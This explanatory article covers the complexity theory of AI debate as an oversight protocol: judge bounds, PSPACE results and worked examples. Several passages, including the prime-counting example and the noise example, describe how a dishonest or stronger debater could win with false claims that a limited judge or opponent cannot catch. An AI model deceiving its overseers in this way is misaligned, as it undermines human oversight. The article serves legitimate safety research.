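# Which party goes to the limit in AI oversight protocols: strong debaters, fixed judges and long transcripts

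## The parties to an oversight protocol and what can grow

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer in front of a judge, normally a human, and training rewards whichever the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one of several oversight protocols, which are sets of rules under which a weaker overseer tries to get reliable answers from stronger systems. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), frames the general problem as whether a trusted party with limited computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a more powerful party that it cannot trust.

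Much of the theory of debate concerns what a protocol can decide "in the limit", which usually refers to the limit of stronger debaters, with the judge's time still restricted. Newcomers can easily misread the phrase as a claim that the truth will come out if the judge is wise and patient enough. Irving and colleagues define the theoretical limit as agents with infinite computing power and judges who must finish in a restricted amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) still describes the standard result in those terms, with unbounded debaters and a bounded judge. The exchange between the debaters may also grow. The judge is bounded deliberately, because a judge with unlimited time could work out the answer alone, whereas the attraction of debate, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it, is that it extends oversight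 to computations the judge could not feasibly perform.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled earlier would have missed the expedited service, or even the passport problem itself. The debate therefore continues until one debater can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

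The judge never hears most of what bears on the choice. The debaters don't compare the beaches or look up Alaskan summer temperatures, and if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. If a debate has ten statements, with ten plausible choices for each, the tree of possible debates has ten billion paths, and the judge follows one of them. That path is informative only under optimal play, where each debater uses the best strategy available against the other. Then, if Alice had a stronger reply than the one she gave, she would have given it. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

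Papers in this field often call the debaters "provers" and the judge a "verifier". A round is one exchange of messages between the debaters, and the transcript is the full record of their messages.

### The quantities that can vary

Question size, written n, is the number of bits needed to write the question down. Theorists state the other bounds as functions of n. When they speak of a limit, they usually mean that n grows, and they ask how fast the other bounds must grow with it.

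The debaters' computing power may be unlimited, or it may have a bound that depends on n. The bound may differ between the honest and the dishonest debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's running time but not the dishonest debater's. Its definition has separate parameters for the judge's running time and the number of times the judge consults a human.

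In the formal model, the judge is an algorithm that can put questions to a person, rather than the person themselves. Each question is a human-judgement query. The model represents the person as an oracle, which returns an answer in one step and whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Theorists count queries separately from computing steps because human attention is scarce. The 2023 paper uses the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts. A contract can be of any length, and the aim is to show a human rater only a fixed number of sentences from it. The debaters may also consult the oracle, but their queries represent what a trained system already knows about how people judge, so only the judge's queries take up anybody's time.

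The number of rounds can stay constant or grow with n. It does not determine the length of the transcript, because a debater can send a long message in a single round. The length of the transcript also does not determine how much the judge reads. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits that the judge inspects and set no limit on the number of rounds.

### Three meanings of "fixed judge"

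A judge can be fixed by having it follow one unchanging procedure. In a small image-recognition experiment in the 2018 paper, the judge was a classifier trained in advance, and it stayed unchanged while the experimenters computed the debaters' best play. Training the judge together with the debaters would have assumed access to the truth during the game, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Formal definitions often fix the judge in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters a separate set of strategies for each question size but uses a single judge algorithm for all sizes. A fixed procedure can still need much more computation on larger inputs, just as long division takes far longer with four-hundred-digit numbers than with four-digit ones.

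"Fixed" can also mean that the judge has a polynomial time budget, so its running time is at most some fixed power of n, such as n squared. Or it can mean that the budget is constant, so the judge gets the same number of steps, minutes or queries however long the question is.

As questions get longer, a polynomial-time judge's budget soon exceeds a human's fixed one. A judge allowed n squared steps for a question of n bits gets 10,000 steps at n = 100 and a trillion at n = 1,000,000. At one step per second, these take just under three hours and about 32,000 years. A person with an hour has time for 3,600 steps, so they could follow the n-squared procedure only on questions of up to 60 bits, or seven typed characters. Theorists still count polynomial time as feasible because they usually compare it with exponential growth, and 2 to the power n is already about 10 to the power 30 at n = 100.

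A constant number of queries can still be large, because growth rates ignore constant factors. It could be three or three million.

A judge can be constant in one respect and grow in another. In the 2023 definition, the number of human-judgement queries should ideally be constant, but the judge's running time may grow in proportion to n. Irving and colleagues also consider a person who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. That limit stays fixed as the debate gets longer, but the number of three-statement windows to check grows from 98 in a debate of 100 statements to 998 in a debate of 1,000.

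People are not strictly fixed procedures, since the same person may carry out the same check correctly one day and wrongly the next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which concerns one person questioning one model, accounts for this with guarantees that depend on two error rates per round. The first is how often a check passes a false claim, and the second is how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Most of the debate theorems have no counterpart to the second rate.

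### A limit as an order of choices

A limit statement about debate can be read as a series of choices, each made with knowledge of the earlier ones. First, someone names a kind of problem, such as deciding whether the first player can win from a given board position. The protocol designer then picks a judging procedure and a time budget for all problems of that kind, such as n squared steps for a question of size n. Next, a particular question arrives, of any size. Finally, the debaters play, with whatever computing power the statement specifies.

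The designer must fix the judge before seeing the question. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because whenever the answer is yes, a judge who always says yes is correct, takes no time and needs no debaters. The exponent in the budget must also be fixed in advance, because a budget that could keep rising from n squared to n cubed to n to the fourth as questions get longer would not be polynomial.

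Because the judge's procedure is fixed first, the debaters can look for weaknesses in it. With more computing power, they search more thoroughly, both for good arguments and for ways to mislead. A theorem of this form therefore has to rule out successful deception by every opponent it allows, however strong.

A claim about what happens as judges improve would instead hold the question and the debaters fixed and vary the judge, and it needs its own proof. Whether training ever brings real AI systems to optimal play is a question about yet another limit, taken over the course of training. The statements described here assume optimal play.

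### Complexity classes in plain words

A protocol's reach is the class of problems it decides correctly under its stated assumptions about each party. Theorists describe reach with complexity classes, which group yes-or-no problems by the worst-case resources needed to solve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents the standard examples as formulas of logic, but they are easier to picture as a panel of switches wired to a lamp. The question describes the wiring, and n grows with the size of the panel.

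P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a lamp is lit, given the wiring and the position of every switch. The computer only has to trace the wiring once.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether any setting of 100 on-off switches lights a lamp. A setting that works proves the answer is yes, since anyone can try it. Finding one may be much harder, because there are about 10^30 settings.

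The polynomial hierarchy extends this to games with a fixed number of turns. Suppose Alice, who wants the lamp on, sets half the switches, and then Bob, who wants it off, sets the rest. The problem is to decide whether Alice has a setting that lights the lamp whatever Bob does. Her setting is no longer enough to prove that she does, because a proof would have to cover all of Bob's replies. Each additional turn moves the problem one level up the hierarchy, but within a level the number of turns stays the same as the panel grows.

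PSPACE contains every problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether Alice can force the lamp on when she and Bob take turns setting one switch each until none remain. A computer can find out by playing through every line of play in turn and erasing each one before it starts the next. This takes exponential time, but the machine needs to store little more than the current line. Go on boards of every size, with a suitable limit on the length of the game, is among the hardest problems in the class. In the switch game, a larger panel means a longer game, which is why rounds matter so much in the 2018 theorem. It shows that debate reaches PSPACE when the debaters have no limits and the number of rounds may grow polynomially.

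Each of these classes contains the ones before it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*, a Polish news report from late November 2026, still described the question as open. Five days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the analogous statement about polynomials and arithmetic. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this result does not settle P versus NP. Even the separation of P from PSPACE is unproved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If those two classes were equal, some polynomial-time judge could decide each PSPACE problem without debaters, and a debate that reached PSPACE with such a judge would have gained nothing. The usual reading of these results as large gains in reach therefore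 depends on a widely believed conjecture.

### Completeness and soundness

A protocol is complete if an honest debater can successfully defend a true claim, and sound if an honest opponent can defeat a false one. Neither property is useful alone, because a judge can achieve completeness by accepting every claim and soundness by rejecting every claim.

When chance plays a part, the definitions use probabilities. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". In the 2023 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, if the true answer is yes, an honest Alice must win with probability at least c against every possible Bob. If the true answer is no, an honest Bob must keep the probability of a "yes" verdict at or below s against every possible Alice. Here s < 1/2 < c, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them. With c at two thirds and s at one third, the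 majority verdict of 101 independent debates is wrong less than once in 200 times.

That calculation holds only if the errors are independent. UK AISI points out that human biases tend to persist over time and to be shared across judges, so a hundred more debates judged by people with the same false belief would probably repeat the mistake. The definitions take the oracle's answers as given, so a protocol can be complete and sound relative to human judgement and still return a wrong answer where human judgement is wrong. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), lists among the limitations that people may be too biased to judge well, or not clever enough even when the debaters have narrowed the dispute to its simplest facts.

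The words "against every possible Bob" also imply an order in which the debaters choose their strategies. In the 2023 definition, the honest debater commits to a strategy first, and that strategy must work against every opponent. The soundness guarantee in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues reverses this order. A dishonest Alice commits first, and the proof then constructs a Bob whose strategy may depend on hers and who beats her on average over the questions.

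In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use game theory to draw this contrast. A dominant strategy succeeds whatever the opponent does, while a Stackelberg equilibrium describes a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. They consider the Stackelberg guarantee much weaker and argue that training towards dominant strategies is more stable in practice. In both kinds of game, the debaters take turns making statements, and the judge's procedure is set before either debater chooses a strategy.

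## 1981 to 2018: debaters without limits, a polynomial-time judge

The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE predates the proposal to use debate on AI systems. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved an equivalent result about an abstract computer, without any debaters or judges. Later researchers kept the judge's running time polynomial and studied versions in which two opponents have private channels, one opponent flips coins, or the judge skips most of the transcript.

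### Alternating machines

Theorists describe computation with Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. An ordinary machine has one possible next step at each moment, while a nondeterministic machine may have several and accepts its input if at least one of its possible runs accepts. The problems that nondeterministic machines can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in NP, because a run can guess a short proof and then check it.

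Chandra and colleagues let a machine branch in two ways. At an existential branch, it accepts if at least one continuation leads to acceptance. At a universal branch, it accepts only if every continuation does. They pictured this as parallel processing, in which the machine starts a separate process for each continuation and the parent process combines their answers with "or" or "and".

The same machine can be described as a game between two players. The first wants acceptance and picks the continuation at existential branches, while the second wants rejection and picks at universal branches. The machine accepts exactly when the first player can win however the second plays. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) presents the 1981 model as a game in which two players without computational limits take turns writing strings for polynomially many rounds,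 and a polynomial-time referee then reads the whole transcript and names the winner. In the 1981 definition, acceptance depends on the whole tree of runs, so nobody has to find the winning moves. This has the same effect as assuming perfect players. The time limit applies to each run, which corresponds to one transcript plus the referee's work on it.

The main result is that alternating machines with polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. They can solve no more because an ordinary computer can search the tree one run at a time, as it can in the switch game.

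To show that they can solve that much, Chandra and colleagues used repeated halving. Suppose someone claims that a computer whose entire state fits in 1,000 bits eventually outputs "yes". The computer has at most 2^1000 possible states, or about 10^301, so it must produce its output within that many steps or loop forever. The player defending the claim names the state halfway through the computation. The opponent chooses which half to challenge, the defender names the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 1,000 halvings, the dispute concerns a single step, which is easy to check against the program. The transcript contains about 1,000 states of 1,000 bits each, so about a million bits are enough to settle a claim about a computation of up to 10^301 steps. In general, a computation with memory S takes alternating time of about S squared.

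If alternating machines are limited to polynomial memory instead of polynomial time, their games can last exponentially many moves, and they can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger. The players are perfect in both versions, so any gain comes from the longer game.

### One prover and a source of coin flips

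In the alternating game, the opponent always picks the most damaging challenge. In 1985, Christos Papadimitriou asked what would happen if the opponent chose its moves by flipping coins. As Feigenbaum recounts, these "games against nature" still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, provided the referee accepts true claims with probability at least one half and false claims with probability below one half. That condition is weak, because the two probabilities may be far too close to tell apart by repeating the game.

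An interactive proof has one prover, with unlimited computing power, and a verifier with polynomial time and random coins. The verifier's chance of accepting a true claim must be clearly higher than its chance of accepting a false one, and repetition can widen this gap. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that interactive proofs also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call it surprising that random questioning achieves as much as a clever opponent.

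In the halving game, a challenger who chooses halves by flipping coins would normally miss a false claim. The claim may be wrong in only one half at each stage, so the challenger would follow the error through 1,000 halvings with a probability of 2^-1000. Shamir's proof avoids this by turning the claim into statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false statement is wrong at almost every point the verifier might pick.

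For questions with a complete mathematical definition, adding a second debater does not let the judge decide any more questions than one debater would. The case for a second debater in AI oversight depends on human judgement, because IP = PSPACE can fail when the computation consults a person as a black box, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out.

### Competing provers with private messages

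Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied two competing provers in *Making Games Short* (1997). Both provers have unlimited computing power, while the verifier runs in polynomial time and can flip coins. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) defines these "refereed games" as ones in which each prover exchanges messages with the verifier that its opponent cannot see. In AI debate, by contrast, both debaters normally see everything.

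If each prover takes a single private turn, and the turns are simultaneous, the game already reaches PSPACE. An open debate needs polynomially many turns to do the same. With polynomially many private turns, the game reaches EXP. In 2004, Gutoski and Watrous wrote that little was known about games in between, such as those with a constant number of turns.

Theorists have proved that P and EXP differ, so the EXP result means that a polynomial-time verifier in this game can settle problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve alone. The PSPACE result implies the same only if P and PSPACE differ, which no one has proved.

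Limiting a debater's memory can let the protocol decide harder problems. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, considered players with unlimited computing power who may forget some of what happened earlier in the game. If the player arguing for "yes" is forgetful and the opponent is not, the game can decide every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. A forgetful player cannot adapt its later answers to its earlier ones, so the referee can catch it in contradictions.

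### Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues applied the open version of the game to AI oversight. Chandra and colleagues had already introduced the underlying question in different terms, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. For the theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. They gave the AI debaters unlimited computing power, so only the judge's computation was limited.

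By Theorem 1, for every problem L in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in the debate game, with polynomially many steps, solves L.

The proof uses a textbook result about PSPACE. For any L in the class, there is a polynomial-time algorithm H, and a number of statements m that grows at most polynomially with the size of the question q, such that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when

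∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

with m variables in total. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula therefore holds if there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂, and so on, for which H returns 1. To turn this into a debate, let Alice choose x₀, x₂ and the other even-numbered statements, let Bob choose the odd-numbered ones, and let H judge the result.

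If the formula is true, Alice has an opening statement that keeps it true whatever Bob replies. She has another such statement for each possible reply, and so on until H returns 1. If the formula is false, Bob can answer any opening with a reply that keeps it false, and so on until H returns 0. The verdict is therefore correct when both debaters play optimally.

Theorem 1 shows only that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. The converse follows from the 1981 tree search, which uses polynomial memory to work out who wins any open debate with a polynomial-time judge and polynomially many statements of polynomial length. Debates of this kind therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

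The theorem allows a different judge H for each problem. H checks moves and counts the score for a question about Go, and does arithmetic for a question about prime numbers. A designer who uses human judges can choose their instructions but has much less control over how they reach a verdict.

A single judge for one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, such as the game with switches and a lamp, can handle every other problem in the class if each question is first translated into that form. This moves part of the judge's work into the translation. A polynomial-time translation always exists, but its running time may involve a higher power of n for some problems than for others, and someone has to trust the translation.

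### What each extra statement buys

Irving and colleagues tabulate how the range of problems a debate can settle grows with the number of statements, and they pair each length with a method of training AI systems.

| Statements | When the answer is "yes" | Reach | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H accepts the question alone | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | Some x makes H accept | NP | Reinforcement learning |
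| 2 | Some x makes H accept against every y | Level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy | Two-round games |
| k, a fixed number | Alice can win in k alternating statements | Level k of the hierarchy | k-round games |
| Polynomially many | Alice can win in a number of statements that grows with n | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

If the debaters make no statements, the judge answers alone, and their abilities make no difference. This resembles supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce answers that people can already give. If Alice makes one statement, she can offer a proof that she found through a search far beyond the judge's abilities, and the judge can check it. This is like reinforcement learning, in which a system finds behaviour that people could not have produced themselves but can recognise as good.

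Bob's reply lets the judge settle claims about everything Alice left out. Suppose there are a million possible holiday destinations, and the judge can reliably say which of any two is better. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Under optimal play, Alice must name the best of the million, and the judge makes only one comparison. Without Bob, her answer would be hard to check, because a short description of one destination does not show that it is better than the other 999,999.

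The debaters are equally powerful and the judge has polynomial time in every row of the table. Only the number of statements changes. Alice, with unlimited computing power, may know who wins from a given Go position, but if she can make only one statement, the judge can verify only claims in NP. More computing power would not help her, because she needs an opponent and enough turns to play out the decisive line of moves.

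As far as anyone knows, no fixed number of turns, however large, is enough for all of PSPACE. A limit of 1,000 statements keeps the debate at level 1,000 of the polynomial hierarchy, even when the questions grow to a million bits. Chandra and colleagues had already matched the levels of the hierarchy to the number of times an alternating machine switches between the two kinds of branch. If P and NP were equal, contrary to what is believed, every row with a fixed number of statements would collapse into P, and the extra turns would add no power.

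The table also depends on the honest debater finding the necessary moves. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number has no divisor ending in 7. If the claim is false, Bob can refute it by naming such a divisor, which the judge can check with one division. But if Bob cannot find one, Alice wins with a false claim. The formula covers every possible reply, including those a real debater could not compute. More rounds would not help Bob find the divisor, and a longer debate gives the honest side more moves to find.

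Brown-Cohen and colleagues objected in their 2023 paper that the 2018 framework assumes the honest debater can simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, and that it leaves open whether the dishonest side would have an advantage if both had limits. In a 2025 paper with further co-authors, they called the assumption of two unbounded debaters too strong. Irving and colleagues themselves warned that the debaters must be roughly matched, because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he cannot refute. They suggested using the same trained network for both sides, which makes the debaters equally capable. However, a false claim still survives if neither debater can find the divisor of the 600-digit number.

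### Counting primes

One example in the 2018 paper is a debate over how many primes lie below a given limit. Checking whether one number is prime takes polynomial time. Counting all the primes below the limit is much harder, because the number of candidates doubles with each bit added to the limit.

There are 25 primes from 1 to 100. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 26. At least one of them must then be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. The debate could go like this:

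| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–91, 1 in 92–94 | 92–94 |
| 92–94 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 92–93, 0 in 94 | 92–93 |
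| 92–93 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 92, 1 in 93 | 93 |

After seven divisions, Alice is committed to the claim that 93 is prime. The judge finds that 93 is 3 times 31, so Bob wins.

The judge checks seven sums, such as 15 + 11 = 26, and then tests a single number, without ever seeing the column of true counts. If a sum is wrong, Alice loses at once. If she had truthfully claimed 25, she could have given the correct count for every range Bob chose, and Bob could not have won because the debate would have ended with a correct claim about one number.

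The same procedure works for all numbers of up to 100 bits. There are 2^100 of them, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so 100 halvings reduce the range to a single number. At each halving, Alice gives two counts of at most about 100 bits each, and Bob uses one bit to choose between them. The transcript is about 20,000 bits long, or 2,500 typed characters. The judge does 100 additions and tests one number of up to 31 digits. A computer can do this almost instantly, but a person with pencil and paper would struggle with the final test.

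The debaters have to know the counts. At n = 100, testing the candidates one by one at a billion per second would take them about 40 trillion years. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^15. At a billion steps per second, ignoring constant factors, that is 13 days for one count, and the debate requires new counts as it proceeds. For 200-bit numbers, the judge needs only 200 additions and one test of a longer number, but the same counting method would take the debaters about 10^30 steps per count, which is about 10^15 times as many as for 100 bits and would take 40 trillion years.

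Suppose now that Alice can compute the counts and Bob cannot. She adds one to the true total and, at every halving, hides the surplus in one of the two halves. Bob can only guess which. For the numbers up to 100, he has a 1 in 128 chance of following the error through all seven choices. For 100-bit numbers, his chance is about 8 × 10^-31. The judge and the number of rounds are unchanged, but a false count now wins almost every time. An honest Alice who could not compute the counts would also struggle, because she could not divide her own total correctly.

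Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to simulations, such as a physical process that runs for exponentially many steps. Alice gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. This works only when each step has one correct outcome. If the process includes random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game.

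### Judges who see a few statements at a time

A polynomially long debate may be too long for a person to follow as a whole. Irving and colleagues point out that, in theory, debate still reaches all of PSPACE when the judge can follow only a sliding window of three statements, as long as the statements have polynomial size. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and then looking at the final score, without understanding the players' strategy.

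The judge can check the prime-counting debate in windows of three statements. In one window, Alice divides 26 into 15 and 11, Bob chooses the upper half, and Alice divides 11 into 6 and 5. The judge checks that 6 and 5 add up to 11. As long as each statement names its range, this check requires nothing from earlier in the debate. The final check requires only Alice's last division, Bob's last choice and a primality test.

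More generally, the debaters can repeat in each statement whatever the judge would otherwise have to remember, such as the whole Go board after every move. This makes the statements longer but lets the judge remember less. The judge still has to check every window, and the theorem assumes that each check is correct. Irving and colleagues thought that people restricted to windows might judge less well or make more mistakes, because judging this way is less natural.

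A much earlier result lets the judge skip most of the transcript. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995), two powerful players write out a debate of polynomial length. The judge flips O(log n) coins, where n is the input length, to choose a constant number of bits from the debate, and reads only those. This is enough to decide every problem in PSPACE with a bounded chance of error.

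The players write their statements in an error-correcting code, in which the encoded versions of any two different messages differ in many places, so a few random bits can reveal a problem that the verifier would probably miss in ordinary text. At the end, the player arguing for "yes" adds a coded proof that a judge who had read the chosen statements in full would have ruled in its favour, or that the opponent had encoded a statement badly. Human debaters do not speak in such codes, and a person could not make sense of isolated bits from one. The verifier is an algorithm that needs the exact rules of the problem.

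### The paper's own caveats

Irving and colleagues describe the link to complexity classes as an analogy. They conclude that, in principle, the only limits could be the models' capacity and people's ability to train them, rather than the judge's supervision, but they do not expect practical machine learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also read the theorem as evidence that a threshold of judge quality exists, although a theorem about chosen algorithms does not show whether people are above it.

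The model judge has limited time but makes no errors, and its debaters have no limits. Irving and colleagues listed both simplifications among the reasons for developing richer theory. "Polynomially many" statements can also be far more than anyone would sit through, and Irving and colleagues note that a practical debate must settle after a reasonably small number. Go is in PSPACE only if the length of the game is limited, because players can construct games of more than 10^47 moves.

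"AI safety via debate" proposes letting a debater argue that the debate is too short to settle the question. In a debate limited to 100 moves, Alice could claim that the game will last longer. She then plays to delay the result, and Bob plays to win quickly. If he wins within 100 moves, her claim was wrong. Otherwise the judge learns that 100 moves were not enough, which is safer than a confident wrong answer. The judge must reward such claims only when the debater can defend them, or both debaters could avoid every hard question by claiming that it cannot be settled.

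The theorem also gives no guarantee for play that is only close to optimal, which is the most a real system could achieve. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near the optimum would still try to be honest, even if they sometimes overlooked an argument. They called this hope far from a solid argument. They expected that adding randomness to the model would let theorists define and analyse approximately optimal play, but they did not do so in the paper.

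## What a stronger judge would add to the 2018 result

Theorem 1 gives the debaters unlimited computing power and the judge polynomial time. A stronger judge can be considered separately by keeping the debaters perfect and letting the number of statements grow polynomially with the length of the question. For a wide range of judges, the problems debate can solve are still those in PSPACE. Debate can solve more only when the judge can solve problems outside PSPACE on its own, and the debaters then add nothing.

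### From one clause to exponential time

In the game with switches and a lamp, suppose the wiring is a list of clauses. Each clause names positions for three switches, such as "switch 3 on, or switch 8 off, or switch 20 on", and the lamp lights if every clause has at least one switch in the position it names. Once Alice and Bob have set all the switches, a polynomial-time judge would check the whole list, but a much weaker judge can leave that search to Bob. If the lamp is off, Bob names a clause that failed. The judge looks up its three switches and rules for Bob if all three are in the wrong position. With 1,000 clauses, this replaces up to 3,000 lookups with three.

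This game is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, so a judge who checks one clause can decide any problem in the class once someone has translated the question into switches. The judge needs memory proportional only to the logarithm of n, enough to keep its place in the question and the transcript. By the space hierarchy theorem, a computer with so little memory cannot solve every PSPACE problem alone, so this judge certainly gains from debate. The gain for a polynomial-time judge depends on the unproved belief that P and PSPACE differ.

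A judge with polynomial memory and unlimited time can solve every PSPACE problem alone, and debaters don't let it solve any others. Carral (2021), in *The Polynomial Hierarchy*, summarises the depth-first search that keeps the alternating machines of 1981 within PSPACE. The same search can predict the outcome of this debate, because running the judge's procedure on each transcript also needs only polynomial memory. A judge with exponential time can solve the problems in EXP with or without debaters, because searching exponentially many transcripts, with exponential time for each, still takes exponential time.

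*Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) collects results on weaker judges that have little memory and must read the debate once, from start to finish. The table combines these results with the cases above.

| Judge | What the judge decides alone | Reach with perfect debaters and polynomially many statements |
|---|---|---|
| Constant memory, one reading | Regular languages | Regular languages |
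| Logarithmic memory, one reading | Problems solvable in logarithmic memory | P |
| Checks one clause, can look back | At most the problems solvable in logarithmic memory | PSPACE |
| Polynomial time | P | PSPACE |
| Polynomial memory | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Exponential time | EXP | EXP |

Regular languages are patterns that a machine can recognise with a fixed amount of memory, such as whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. A judge this limited cannot use the debaters' help, however good they are, so debate adds nothing at either end of the table. The second and third rows differ only in whether the judge can look back at the transcript. If it can't, a judge with logarithmic memory no longer stores most of the switch settings by the time Bob names a clause.

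Random spot checks can make up for some of this weakness. Demirci and Say show that a constant-memory judge that flips a constant number of coins can reach P. In their proof, the judge needs to follow several pointers as they move over the question, but can follow only one. It picks one at random, keeps the choice secret, and takes Alice's word for the others. The debate then starts again with a new random choice. If there are four pointers and Alice lies about one of them in every repetition, she has about a 0.3% chance of getting through 20 repetitions undetected. A judge with logarithmic memory, polynomial time and no limit on coin flips reaches PSPACE even with a single reading. Theorists still study judges that flip coins, as in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026).

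A judge with polynomial memory does gain from debate if the debate can be exponentially long. Debate can then solve any problem in EXP, the same class that the alternating Turing machines of 1981 solve with polynomial memory.

### Trading judge strength for statements

A stronger judge extends the reach of a debate with a fixed number of statements. The polynomial hierarchy provides a way to measure the effect. *Polynomial Time Hierarchy and Nonuniform Complexity* (Beame and Giotis, 2004) defines the hierarchy's levels with oracles, which let a machine at one level get the answer to any problem from the level below. In a lecture, Hirsch (2025) defines the levels in terms of "there is" and "for every" and presents this definition as equivalent. Under this definition, a problem belongs to level k if the answer is "yes" exactly when some statement w turns the question into a true instance of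 a suitable problem from level k − 1. Each statement therefore lowers the level of the question by one.

Suppose a debate has k ≥ 1 statements and a polynomial-time judge with an oracle for level j. The statements remove k levels, and the judge can settle the remaining question at level j, so the debate reaches level k + j. It cannot go higher, because the whole game is a formula with k alternating quantifiers followed by a question that the judge decides with the level-j oracle.

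If Alice and Bob take turns setting five blocks of switches on a panel, with Alice going first and last, a polynomial-time judge has to see all five moves. A judge that can solve NP problems needs only four, because it can work out whether Alice has a winning final move. A judge with a level 2 oracle needs only three, and one with a level 5 oracle needs no debate. Similarly, a strong Go player may recognise a won position long before the end of the game.

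A judge at level 3 saves three statements, so a game with 1,000 turns still needs 997 and a game with a million turns still needs 999,997. This saving makes no difference to reach when the number of statements may grow polynomially, which is why the polynomial-time and polynomial-memory judges in the table both have a reach of PSPACE. The saving is also small for the computation it requires. To save one statement on a panel with 100 switches in Alice's last block, the judge must be able to search about 10^30 settings for one that Alice could have named.

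### A threshold of judge quality

The judges so far never make mistakes and differ only in time, memory and access to oracles. People also differ in how often they are wrong and what they are wrong about. Irving and colleagues discuss this problem in terms of belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes. Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues write that the PSPACE argument points to "some threshold of judge performance" above which only the capacity of the AI models limits debate in practice, but they leave open whether people are above it.

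A protocol has a threshold at judge quality 10 if it fails with every judge below 10 and always works with judges at 10 or above. A judge of quality 20 is then no improvement on one of quality 10. A protocol works only in the limit if, for example, its error rate is 1/q for a judge of quality q, because the error rate tends to zero as judges improve but never reaches zero with any actual judge. The 2018 paper proposes something like a threshold. Even this goes further than Theorem 1, which does not rank human judges by quality.

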